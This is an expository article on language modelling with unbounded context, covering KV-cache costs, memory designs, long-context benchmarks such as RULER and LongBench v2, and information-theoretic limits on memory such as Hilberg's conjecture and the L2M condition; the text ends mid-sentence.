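# Language modelling with unbounded context: what a model needs to use ever longer inputs

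## The task, the cost of remembering, and how success is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and the model generates text by predicting one token, appending it, and predicting the next. In unbounded-context language modelling, the model may use all of the preceding text, which has no maximum length. Ordinary models have a maximum, called the context window. Recent windows reach a million tokens or more. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) connects this growth with the use of models as agents on long jobs such as software engineering and scientific research.

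In *Linear Attention via Orthogonal Memory*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) define the task formally as predicting the next token from the probability $p(y_{\text{next}} \mid X)$, given a context $X = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$ with $n \to \infty$. This is difficult because any fixed-size memory eventually becomes too small to hold $X$ word for word, and if the work per token grows with $n$, eventually no hardware can keep up. Experiments can only approximate infinite length, which they do by testing a model on inputs far longer than those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, tested on up to 128,000 with a single 80 GB GPU, and called that "almost unbounded".

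### Loss and perplexity

At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for the GPT-2 tokenizer that Zhang and colleagues used). The next-token loss at that position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

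Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same as a model that guesses evenly among 20 candidates.

On a long document, the evaluator also has to decide how much of the preceding text the model sees. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to fix a limit $K$ and predict each token from the $K$ tokens before it, or from all the preceding tokens if there are fewer than $K$. Repeating the evaluation on the same text with a larger $K$ measures how much the extra context helps prediction on average.

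### Attention and the KV cache

Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones is attention. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. For the token at position $t$, with keys of dimension $d$, the output is

$$\text{Attn}(q_t) = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

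The dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ measures how well token $i$ matches the current query. The softmax, the fraction on the right, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The sum runs over every earlier position because the weights depend on the query, which does not exist until token $t$ arrives. Suppose page 3 of a contract gives a penalty rate that is needed to answer a question on page 900. Nothing on page 3 shows that the rate will be needed, so the safe approach is to keep the key and value from page 3 and compare them with each later query.

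A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so later tokens don't change them, and the model can compute them once and store them. This store is called the KV cache, and *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) describes it as the standard way to avoid recomputation during generation.

### What a million tokens cost

There are two bills, one for comparisons and one for storage.

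Token number $t$ needs $t$ query-key comparisons per head and layer, so a text of $T$ tokens needs $T(T+1)/2$. For a million tokens that is about $5 \times 10^{11}$. A model with 32 layers and 32 query heads in each repeats this 1,024 times, for about $5 \times 10^{14}$ dot products, and ten million tokens take a hundred times as many. All of these comparisons happen during prefill, when the model reads the input. During decode, when the model produces output one token at a time, each new token after a million tokens of input needs another million comparisons per head and layer.

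Storage follows from the model's dimensions. The cache takes

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

bytes for each token, where the 2 stands for a key plus a value. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and its numbers take 16 bits. From its published configuration file, *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on caches as long-term memory for personal assistants, gets $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072$ bytes. A million tokens therefore take 131 GB. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 16.8 GB at 128,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B, which is the same rate. That is already about as much as the model's own weights (eight billion parameters at two bytes each), and a million tokens would overflow the 80 GB memory of an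 Nvidia H100 GPU before the weights went in.

These figures already include one large saving. In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values; in Llama models, several query heads share one set. For Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management* puts the cache at 336 GB without sharing and 42 GB with it. Later models reduce the cache further. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector from which it can rebuild keys and values, and needs 1,152 bytes per token per layer, compared with 4,096 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen3.6-27B keeps a full cache in only 16 of its 64 layers. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates that this takes 65,536 bytes per token, half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has less than a third of the parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared 15 architectures and found that the cache ranged from 305 GiB per million tokens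 (Llama-3.1-70B) down to 1.9 GiB (Jet-Nemotron-2B), though part of that gap reflects model size.

All these savings reduce the memory needed per token, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Only layers that replace the cache entirely with something else avoid this growth.

### Ways to keep the past

The simplest policy is to keep the full KV cache. Nothing gets lost, and the cost is the one just worked out.

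A sliding window keeps the keys and values of a fixed number of recent tokens and discards the rest, so the computation per token stops growing. Information can still come from somewhat further back than the window, because the keys and values of its oldest tokens were computed partly from tokens before them. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) gives the maximum reach as the number of layers times the length of the memory. Text further back than that cannot affect the model's predictions.

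A fixed-size memory replaces the past with a summary that the model updates at each token. Recurrent models and linear attention work this way. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the summary is a running average of the context along 64 fixed directions, so it takes up the same space for a page as for a library. The average may blur details that a later question needs.

The remaining option is to let the store grow but have each query read only part of it. Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Landmark Attention*, attach a special token to each block of text and train the attention to pick blocks through those tokens. Kubicek and colleagues describe the general arrangement as an indexer that selects $k$ keys and an attention step that reads only those, whatever the length of the text. Finding the right keys also takes computation, and can account for most of the total. The store still takes up memory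 as well. In Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, the cache of a single layer takes 10 GiB at ten million tokens.

### Two demands on length extrapolation

Developers often train on sequences much shorter than the ones they want the model to handle, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The longest sequence in training is the training length, and handling longer sequences without further training is length extrapolation. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that successful length extrapolation requires perplexity to stay stable or fall as the text grows past the training length, and the model to use the entire context effectively.

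The first demand is easy to meet with little compute. A sliding-window model trained on 4,000 tokens can process a text of four million with no rise in perplexity, because it attends to a window of the same length at every step. But by the end of the text, it can't use anything from the first 3.9 million tokens. A model with standard full attention can use every earlier token, but it often predicts poorly beyond its training length, for reasons related to how it encodes positions.

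Leng and colleagues define the second demand, random context access, as the ability to attend at any step to any subset of the preceding tokens, in a way that depends on the data and loses no information. A sliding window does not meet this definition because it cannot reach tokens outside the window, nor does a fixed-size state, because it loses information. Sparse attention with a predetermined pattern, such as every hundredth token, fails because the pattern does not depend on the data. Full attention satisfies the definition, and attention over selected blocks approximates it.

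This definition covers which tokens a model can access, not whether it uses them. Many of the models that fail the tests described below have full attention. Some applications may also not need lossless access. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) starts from the intuition that a longer context should improve prediction without the model "having to recall every detail". But on retrieval tests at up to 128,000 tokens, full attention beat that paper's own method by a wide margin, and it also beat the other alternatives tested there. A good summary of the earlier text may be enough for predicting a novel, but it plainly isn't enough for a legal file or a codebase.

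Average loss can also hide poor recall, because few tokens may depend on distant details. Suppose ten tokens in a 100,000-token document can be predicted only from some distant detail, and a model without access to it incurs 10 nats of extra loss on each. The average loss rises by 0.001 nats, which raises a perplexity of 15 to 15.015. That change would be easy to miss, even though the model would be useless to someone who needed those ten tokens.

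Experiments have found that a model can have low perplexity on long texts without understanding them well. *LongHeads* (2024) tested a method that reads only a local window and found that it had low perplexity at 32,000 tokens but found a number hidden in the text only about 10% of the time. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, reached a perplexity comparable to that of models built for long contexts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three more studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track comprehension. The survey also describes LongPPL, a metric that computes perplexity only over the tokens that depend on the context, and reports that it correlates well with performance on long-context tasks. The problem with ordinary perplexity is therefore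 mainly that it averages over all tokens, including a great many that any model can predict from the last paragraph.

### The tests

PG-19 is the standard text for measuring perplexity over long documents. Rae and colleagues built it from 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919, with 100 books held out for testing. The average book has 69,000 words, compared with 3,600 for an article in WikiText-103, the earlier benchmark. PG-19 can show whether more context lowers the loss on natural prose. For the reason just given, it is a poor measure of recall, and books of that length are too short to test a model on a million tokens of continuous text. The books have also been free on the web for years, so they may be in the training data of a model pretrained on web text.

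Papers report perplexity on PG-19 per word or per token, and the two cannot be compared directly. Rae and colleagues divide the total loss by the number of words, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared, while Zhang and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens. If a tokenizer produces an average of 1.3 tokens per word, a token-level perplexity of 15 is a word-level perplexity of $15^{1.3}$, or about 34. Rae and colleagues report 33.6 for their best model, and Zhang and colleagues report 15.09 for full attention at 8,192 tokens, so the two models may be about equally good.

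The passkey test, introduced by Mohtashami and Jaggi, measures recall directly by hiding a random five-digit number in a long stretch of filler and asking the model for it. The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, hides a sentence in a pile of essays instead. A model that fails the passkey test has either lost the number or cannot find it. Success is much less informative because, as *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) points out, the answer directly follows the words that the question repeats, which makes the search easy. NoLiMa, a later variant, removes those shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model cannot find the answer by matching words.

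Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, widened the needle test into 13 tasks, which they can generate at any length.

| Task group | Tasks | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 3 | One hidden value: a number in repeated filler (the passkey test), a number in essays, or a 32-digit identifier in essays |
| Needle among decoys | 3 | The value for one key, with three decoys in essays, or with a text made up entirely of decoys (numbers in one task, 32-digit identifiers in the other) |
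| Several values | 1 | All four values that share a key |
| Several queries | 1 | The values for four different keys |
| Variable tracking | 1 | All five variable names that a chain of four assignments links to one value |
| Common words | 1 | The ten words that occur 30 times each, among others that occur three times each |
| Frequent words | 1 | The three most frequent words in a long coded text |
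| Question answering | 2 | The answer to a question whose source paragraphs sit among irrelevant ones |

Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 models on 500 examples per task and length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which its average over the 13 tasks stays above 85.6%, the score of Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but nearly all fell below the threshold before the length their makers advertised. GPT-4 was advertised at 128,000 tokens and had an effective length of 64,000. One open model with an advertised window of a million tokens scored below the threshold even at 4,000. That result reflects the threshold as much as the model, because a model that scores below 85.6% at every length gets an effective length of zero even if its score doesn't fall as the input grows.

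RULER is good at showing where performance starts to drop, because Hsieh and colleagues chose tasks that most models can do on short inputs. They say they could not verify that counting made-up words predicts anything about summarising real reports. Papers also obtain their RULER scores in different ways. Leng and colleagues used three of the 13 tasks and fine-tuned their models for the benchmark. Kubicek and colleagues ran all 13 up to ten million tokens, but used only 20 prompts per task beyond one million, so one answer changes a task's score by five points.

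*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) tests reasoning as well as retrieval. It scatters the sentences of 20 simple reasoning tasks from an older benchmark, bAbI, through PG-19 books, with ready-made sets up to ten million tokens. One text might contain "Mary got the milk there" and, much later, "Mary travelled to the hallway", and the model must say where the milk is. A search for sentences about milk finds the first fact but misses the second, which is why retrieval by similarity did badly here.

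A BABILong score should be compared with a baseline. With no background text, the median model answered 99% of the one-fact questions but only 38% of those that need three facts, so a low score at a million tokens may have little to do with length. Leng and colleagues estimate that guessing scores about 0.3, because the answers come from a short list of possibilities. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that, because the vocabulary is small, a model fine-tuned on the tasks can learn which few names and objects belong to the facts and ignore everything else. High scores from fine-tuned models therefore show that a memory can carry a few facts of a known type over a great distance, but not that it would keep facts of a kind it wasn't trained to keep.

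*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to real use. Its 97 annotators wrote multiple-choice questions about documents they had read or used, such as novels, financial reports, code repositories and chat histories. The 503 questions come with texts of 8,000 to two million words, half of them longer than 54,000 words. Random guessing would score 25%. Human experts scored 53.7% with a 15-minute limit per question, and the best model at the time scored 57.7%. Both scores depend partly on how Bai and colleagues selected the questions, since they sent back any that three smaller models all got right or that a reviewer could answer within three minutes.

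Because the texts are real, a model may already know them. Bai and colleagues tested for this by removing the documents. GPT-4o's score fell from 50.1% to 33.1%, so most of its margin over chance came from reading, but it still scored 40% on questions about single documents without them. The effect of length is hard to isolate in this benchmark because short and long texts come with different kinds of question. Also, when a text exceeded a model's window, Bai and colleagues cut out its middle, so some of the scores on the longest texts come from models that never saw the whole input.

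Small test sets also make scores imprecise. With 503 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about four points either way. Kubicek and colleagues used 60 of the questions, because a full run at these lengths costs too much, and that widens the margin to about 13 points. They also built a test called PaperTrail, which plants invented facts in large collections of recent scientific papers, almost all published after the models' release. Its questions require linking facts from one, two, or at least three papers. PaperTrail keeps RULER's control over length and uses much more natural text, though the linked facts are still artificial.

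## Information theory: how much of the distant past helps prediction

How much memory a language model needs depends partly on the text. If page 900 of a document were unrelated to page 3, a model could discard page 3 without predicting page 900 any worse. Information theory can measure how much information distant parts of a text share, regardless of which model is used.

### Entropy rate and shared information

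The entropy of a random variable is the average of $-\ln p$ over its possible values. A predictor that knew the true probabilities would have exactly this average loss, and no predictor can do better. Let $H(n)$ be the entropy of a run of $n$ consecutive symbols, which can be characters or tokens. The entropy rate is

$$h = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{H(n)}{n}$$

and it is the uncertainty per symbol that remains even with unlimited context.

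Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a block of text $X$ and the block $Y$ that follows it,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ for a predictor that has read $X$. So $I(X;Y)$ is the total loss that an ideal predictor saves on the second block by having read the first. If the two halves of a novel share 500 nats, an ideal predictor that starts in the middle pays 500 nats more over the whole second half than one that started on page one.

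### Hilberg's conjecture

Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by having people guess the next character from the characters before it. He thought the uncertainty levelled off at a context of about 100 characters. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's data on logarithmic axes. As Dębowski recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), a dozen points lay close to a straight line, so $H(n)$, the entropy of a text of $n$ characters, grew roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Hilberg conjectured that this continues for texts of any length.

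If $H(n)$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, as this form of the conjecture states, then $H(n)/n$ falls to zero, and with enough context the next character of any text would be certain. Dębowski finds that unrealistic, though he allows that he may be wrong. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) reports that researchers generally suppose the entropy rate is positive, but *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) still describes the question as open.

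The relaxed form of the conjecture works with either answer. It allows entropy to have a linear part as well, $H(n) = hn + A n^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The linear part cancels in the information between two adjacent blocks of length $n$:

$$I = 2H(n) - H(2n) = A\,(2 - 2^{\beta})\,n^{\beta}$$

The information shared by the two halves of a text of length $L$ therefore grows as $L^{\beta}$. When the text is 100 times longer, the halves share 10 times as much information if $\beta = 0.5$ and 63 times as much if $\beta = 0.9$.

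Simple models of text do not produce power-law growth in the information shared between the two halves of a text. If a hidden Markov model generates the text by moving among a fixed set of $k$ unseen states, the halves share at most $\ln k$ nats. If the source has a fixed number of unknown parameters, the shared information grows only as the logarithm of the length. Dębowski proved that power-law growth occurs when a text of length $n$ refers repeatedly to about $n^{\beta}$ independent facts. A long novel does something similar when it keeps introducing people and places and returning to them.

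Published estimates of $\beta$ range from about 0.5 to 0.95, and much of the spread comes from differences in method. Hilberg based his estimate of 0.5 on human guesses made with at most 100 characters of context, and Shannon's guessing method becomes imprecise for longer contexts. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* reports that later researchers with better entropy estimators also found about 1/2 for texts, and about 1/4 for transcripts of classical music.

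The highest figure, 0.95, comes from a 2015 study in which Dębowski ran compression programs on texts of millions of tokens. The method uses compressed size to estimate entropy, and compares the compressed sizes of a text's two halves with that of the whole. Real compressors waste some space, and if the waste grows with the text, the estimated exponent is too high. Dębowski's *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) shows that Lempel-Ziv compression gives roughly power-law growth even for a simple source with a few parameters, where the true growth is logarithmic. A second code, of his own design, gave logarithmic growth for the simple source and a power law for natural language, so the power law in language is probably real. But in *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013), his method could only give an upper bound on $\beta$. The value of 0.88 that Takahira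 and colleagues obtained in 2016, by compressing up to 7.8 GB of text in six languages, may also be too high. However, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues note in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) that it hardly varied between languages.

Lu and colleagues (2024) got 0.82 on spans of up to 200 symbols, using a nearest-neighbour method and a neural network trained to estimate mutual information. Their estimates are heavily biased. They imply that 50 symbols share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the 150 include the 50.

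### Measuring it with a large language model

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, replaced the unknown true probabilities with those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. They estimated the information shared by the two halves of a text as the difference between the model's total loss on the second half with and without the first half in front of it. The model treats the start of its input as the start of a document, but the second half may begin in the middle of a sentence, so they corrected for this by using counts of token pairs for the first two tokens. They also used a second estimator that avoids the problem by comparing the loss on real pairs of halves with the loss on shuffled pairs.

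The shared information followed a power law over thousands of tokens on both PG-19 and Wikipedia, with both estimators. When the text was split unevenly, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. One of these fits was $4.72 \times L^{0.67}$ nats, which gives about 1,200 nats for a text of 4,096 tokens.

These estimates depend on the quality of the model. The estimated shared information in long texts was lower with DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B than with the 405B model, though its growth still looked closer to a power law than to a logarithm. Chen and colleagues argue that their exponents are probably too low, because using a long first half correctly is harder than predicting the second half alone, so even a strong model misses some of the information the halves share. But both collections are public, and the model may have memorised parts of them, which could distort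 the estimates unpredictably. The measurements also cover only English, and any figure for a million tokens extrapolates far beyond them.

Other evidence also indicates that distant text helps, at least over moderate distances. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four language models falls as they see more context. On web pages, the loss was still falling at 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau. On poems, it seemed to level off. For some kinds of data, the benefit of more history has a clear limit. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, found that on one real-world time series, history older than about 24 hours brought no measurable improvement.

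It is less clear why the loss keeps falling. One explanation is that tokens depend directly on particular tokens far back. Another is that a longer text lets the model identify the topic, author or style more precisely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a version of the second explanation, in which the reader grows more certain of the grammar behind the text. This theory fits most of the measured curves well. The exceptions include the Qwen and Llama models, whose loss keeps falling at the longest contexts, where the theoretical curve flattens out. The difference matters for memory because a short summary can hold a topic or style, but a model needs the earlier detail itself when later tokens depend on it directly.

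An alternative to the power law is growth by a power of the logarithm, which is much slower. *Repeated Sequences* found that this fits some measures of entropy. Those are higher-order entropies, which weight frequent patterns differently from Shannon's, so they do not settle how Shannon's entropy grows.

### Why pairs of tokens mislead

Many studies have measured long-range dependence as the mutual information between two single tokens at a distance $d$, which is easy to estimate because it needs only counts of pairs. It declines slowly with distance. Between characters of web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that it falls as $d^{-0.12}$ at long distances. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) uses the measure to check whether artificial languages resemble natural ones, where it drops from about 2 bits between neighbours to 0.1–0.5 bits at a distance of 512.

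The information shared by two distant tokens can be large even when there is almost nothing to remember. Chen and colleagues give the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. With a vocabulary of 50,257, any two tokens share $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats at any distance, far more than in real language, yet a model only has to remember the previous token. The information between blocks reflects this, because it stays at 10.8 nats however long the text becomes. Chen and colleagues also built two families of artificial sequences in which the information between pairs of tokens declines at the same slow rate. The information between blocks grows as $L^{\beta}$ in one family and only as $\ln L$ in the other.

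Mutual information between pairs of tokens can also understate how much the distant past helps prediction. Suppose a text contains 100 random tokens and repeats them exactly after an unpredictable gap. Two tokens at any fixed distance are rarely copies of each other, so the mutual information between them is close to zero. But a block containing the passage and a block containing its copy share about 1,000 nats of information.

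Sampling error adds to the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the usual estimate for pairs flattens out at long distances because there are too few samples, which makes it look as if dependence lasts. After they corrected for this, the estimate kept declining.

### The L2M condition

After reading the first half of a text, a model can carry only what it has stored into the second half. Chen and colleagues call this stored information the history state, which is the KV cache in a transformer and the hidden state in a recurrent model. They use this constraint to derive a lower limit on memory in three steps.

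First, the model's predictions for the second half depend on the first half only through the history state $z$ and the current token. By a standard result, the data processing inequality, the information that the model can reproduce between the halves is therefore no greater than the information that $z$ and the current token carry. Second, nothing can carry more information than its own entropy. Third, if $z$ consists of $\dim(z)$ numbers stored at a fixed precision, its entropy is at most a constant $C$ times $\dim(z)$, and the current token adds at most $\ln M$ for a vocabulary of size $M$. Together:

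$$I \le C \cdot \dim(z) + \ln M$$

If the information in real text grows as $L^{\beta}$ with length $L$, a model's state must grow at least that fast, or at some length the model will be unable to reproduce all of that information. This is the L2M condition. A full KV cache satisfies it because the cache grows in proportion to $L$. A model with a fixed-size memory fails it at some length unless the developers also make the model larger.

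The limit is very low in absolute terms. A 16-bit number can hold about 11 nats, so in principle 90 of them could hold about 1,000. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers for every token it reads. The condition rules out a fixed-size memory for texts of unlimited length, but it doesn't show that any particular memory is too small at a million tokens.

Satisfying the condition does not guarantee success either, as Chen and colleagues say. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, warn that the information shared between past and future can be far smaller than the memory a perfect predictor needs. Suppose a document lists 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts and later gives the answer to a question about one of them, chosen at random. The two parts share one bit, because the later part reveals only one fact. But a model must store all 1,000 bits to be ready for any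 of the questions. So proofs that count the bits needed for particular recall tasks can give much higher limits than $L^{\beta}$.

### Tests on transformers and state space models

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on artificial sequences of Gaussian numbers in which the information between blocks grows as a power of the length. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate exactly how far each model was from ideal. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 design and two kinds of state space model, Mamba and Mamba2, which are recurrent and have a fixed-size state, on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The transformers' error stayed about the same at every length and position. Mamba did about as well at 256 tokens, but its smaller versions got worse as the sequences grew, and only much larger ones came close to the transformers at 4,096.

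They then trained models from scratch on PG-19, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The perplexities here follow from the losses they report.

| Model | Parameters | Average loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 2.977 | 19.6 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 3.111 | 22.4 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 2.771 | 16.0 |
| Mamba | 370 million | 2.875 | 17.7 |
| Mamba | 790 million | 2.766 | 15.9 |

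At similar sizes, the transformer's loss is 0.10 to 0.13 nats lower than Mamba's. The smallest transformer and the smallest Mamba do about equally well early in a sequence, but the transformer does better later. The largest Mamba predicts early tokens better than a transformer less than half its size, but no longer does so by the end of the sequence.

We would expect this pattern from the L2M condition, but it is weak evidence that the limit on state size is the cause. A larger Mamba model has more of everything else as well as a larger state, and no experiment varied the state alone. The states were also far from full by the count above. A thousand 16-bit numbers could hold about 11,000 nats, several times what the fits imply for a text of 4,096 tokens, and Mamba's state is larger than that. The gap probably has more to do with how well a trained model writes to its state and reads from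 it than with the state's size. Chen and colleagues also caution against concluding that Mamba is the worse design, because its computation grows only in proportion to the length, and a larger Mamba can need less computation than a smaller transformer.

### Why a short window can be enough

Sharan and colleagues proved a bound that seems to limit how much the distant past can help prediction. If the past and future of a sequence share information $I$, the best predictor that uses only the last $\ell$ tokens has an average loss at most $I/\ell$ higher than the best predictor that uses the whole past. A window of $I/\epsilon$ tokens is therefore enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the ideal average loss, however far back the dependencies reach.

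The proof looks at a stretch of $\ell$ tokens that begins at position $\tau$. The chain rule for mutual information divides what the text before $\tau$ shares with the future into one contribution per token:

$$I = \sum_{t \ge \tau} I(x_{<\tau};\, x_t \mid x_\tau, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the extra loss at token $t$ of a predictor given only the text from $\tau$ onwards. No term is negative, so the first $\ell$ terms sum to at most $I$. At each of these $\ell$ tokens, a window of $\ell$ tokens reaches back at least as far as $\tau$, so a predictor using that window has an extra loss no greater than the corresponding term. Its total extra loss over the $\ell$ tokens is therefore at most $I$, and its average is at most $I/\ell$. The same holds for every stretch of $\ell$ tokens.

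Informally, a predictor without access to the past will sometimes predict a token badly, but each such token reveals something about that past and then stays in the window. These errors can't continue forever, because there are only $I$ nats to learn. For a hidden Markov model with a million states, $I$ is at most $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats, so a window of 138 tokens gives an average error of at most 0.1.

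The bound cannot be improved much in general, because Sharan and colleagues found hidden Markov models that need a window of about this length. The result also concerns only the information in the window, not whether a model can learn to use it. The data needed to learn the best predictor by counting grows exponentially with the window length, and under a plausible assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can avoid this for every source.

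### Reconciling the two results

If Hilberg was right, $I$ has no upper limit for natural text, so the theorem gives a window only for a text of a given length. If $\beta = 0.5$ and the halves of a 10,000-token text share 100 nats, the halves of a million-token text share 1,000 nats, because the text is 100 times as long and $100^{0.5} = 10$.

| Text length | Information shared by the halves | Window sufficient for $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Window as a share of the text | Average cost of losing the first half, per token of the second |
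|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 100 nats | 1,000 tokens | 10% | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000 nats | 10,000 tokens | 1% | 0.002 nats |

The window grows as $L^{\beta}$, just like the minimum state in the L2M condition, so the two results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues require a model to capture all the shared information, and that total keeps growing, whereas Sharan and colleagues allow an error of $\epsilon$ per token, and the total averaged over all tokens shrinks as the text gets longer. Whether the number of tokens that trained models read grows similarly is a separate question, which researchers have studied by measuring how the top-p set grows.

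The window in the example is conservative because the theorem covers every kind of source. If entropy followed the formula $hn + An^{\beta}$ exactly, with these numbers, a window of about 150 tokens would be enough for a text of any length. With a higher $\beta$, the theorem gives a much larger window. Extended to a million tokens, the fit of $4.72 \times L^{0.67}$ gives about 49,000 nats, and so a sufficient window of 490,000 tokens, or half the text.

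### What the average hides

In the million-token example, a model loses 1,000 nats by forgetting the first half. That loss could be spread evenly over the second half, where nobody would notice it, or it could fall on just 100 tokens at 10 nats each, like the few tokens that depend on a distant detail in the earlier example. In the second case, the model would give each correct token about 1/22,000 of the probability it should have and fail on all 100. Perplexity would be the same in both cases.

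Real text seems to contain both kinds of loss. Scheibner and colleagues looked at how the models' uncertainty was distributed over tokens as the context grew. About half of the fall in average uncertainty came from a small improvement across most tokens, and the other half came from a growing group of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty.

Sharan and colleagues proved that a predictor with a short window can do well on average while ignoring everything further back. They therefore argued that average error is a poor measure for tasks such as understanding a story. They suggested scoring a model only at selected positions, as question answering does, or giving more weight to uncommon words. LongPPL is close to the first suggestion because it scores only tokens that depend on the context.

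The training loss is also an average over tokens, so a model lowers it only slightly by learning to predict the few tokens that need distant text. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly.

Comparisons between trained models give mixed evidence on whether loss predicts long-context ability. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which studied how small differences in architecture affect the extension of models to longer contexts, found that neither pretraining loss nor long-context training loss correlated well with long-context ability. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* describes an experiment in which researchers extended the context of LLaMA2-7B by several methods and found that perplexity on government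 reports correlated significantly with scores on the needle test, LongBench and RULER. The extended models all started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in their perplexity probably came mostly from how well they handled long inputs.

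## Proofs about memory size and running time

The L2M condition depends on how much information the parts of a real text share, which researchers can only estimate. A counting argument gives a stricter limit without any measurement, if the model must be able to answer any question about what it read.

### Counting the bits

Take a text of $n$ tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of $V$, and a model that must afterwards return the token at whatever position someone names. There are $V^n$ possible texts. If two of them leave the model in the same state, it gives the same answers for both. But the two texts differ in at least one position, so the model is wrong about that position for one of them. A model that never errs needs a different state for every text, and a memory of $b$ bits has only $2^b$ states, so

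$$b \ge n \log_2 V$$

For the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\log_2 V$ is about 15.6. A million tokens therefore need 15.6 million bits, or about 2 MB.

Allowing some mistakes lowers the memory needed only a little. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly still needs about 13.6 bits per token, or 1.7 MB for a million tokens. Natural text needs less because it is more predictable. A model with a perplexity of 15 could in principle compress a text to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits per token, or about 0.5 MB for a million tokens.

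As with the L2M condition, every fixed-size memory fails at some length, but that length can be enormous. Llama-3.1-8B uses 131,072 bytes of KV cache per token, so fifteen tokens take up 2 MB. In the same model, the cache of a 4,096-token sliding window takes up 537 MB, enough to store about 275 million random tokens if they were packed perfectly. A lack of bits is therefore almost never the reason a model with a fixed-size memory fails at 10,000 tokens.

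### Copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied this kind of counting to recurrent models. They define a recurrent model very broadly, as a finite set of states, a rule that computes the next state from the current one and the new token, and a rule that computes the output from the state. This definition covers Mamba, linear attention and the older LSTM networks, and it places no limit on the number of parameters or the computation per token.

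The task is to read a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ and then write it out exactly. Once the model has read the string, its state determines everything it will write, so a model with $|S|$ states can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. There are $D^L$ strings, and therefore

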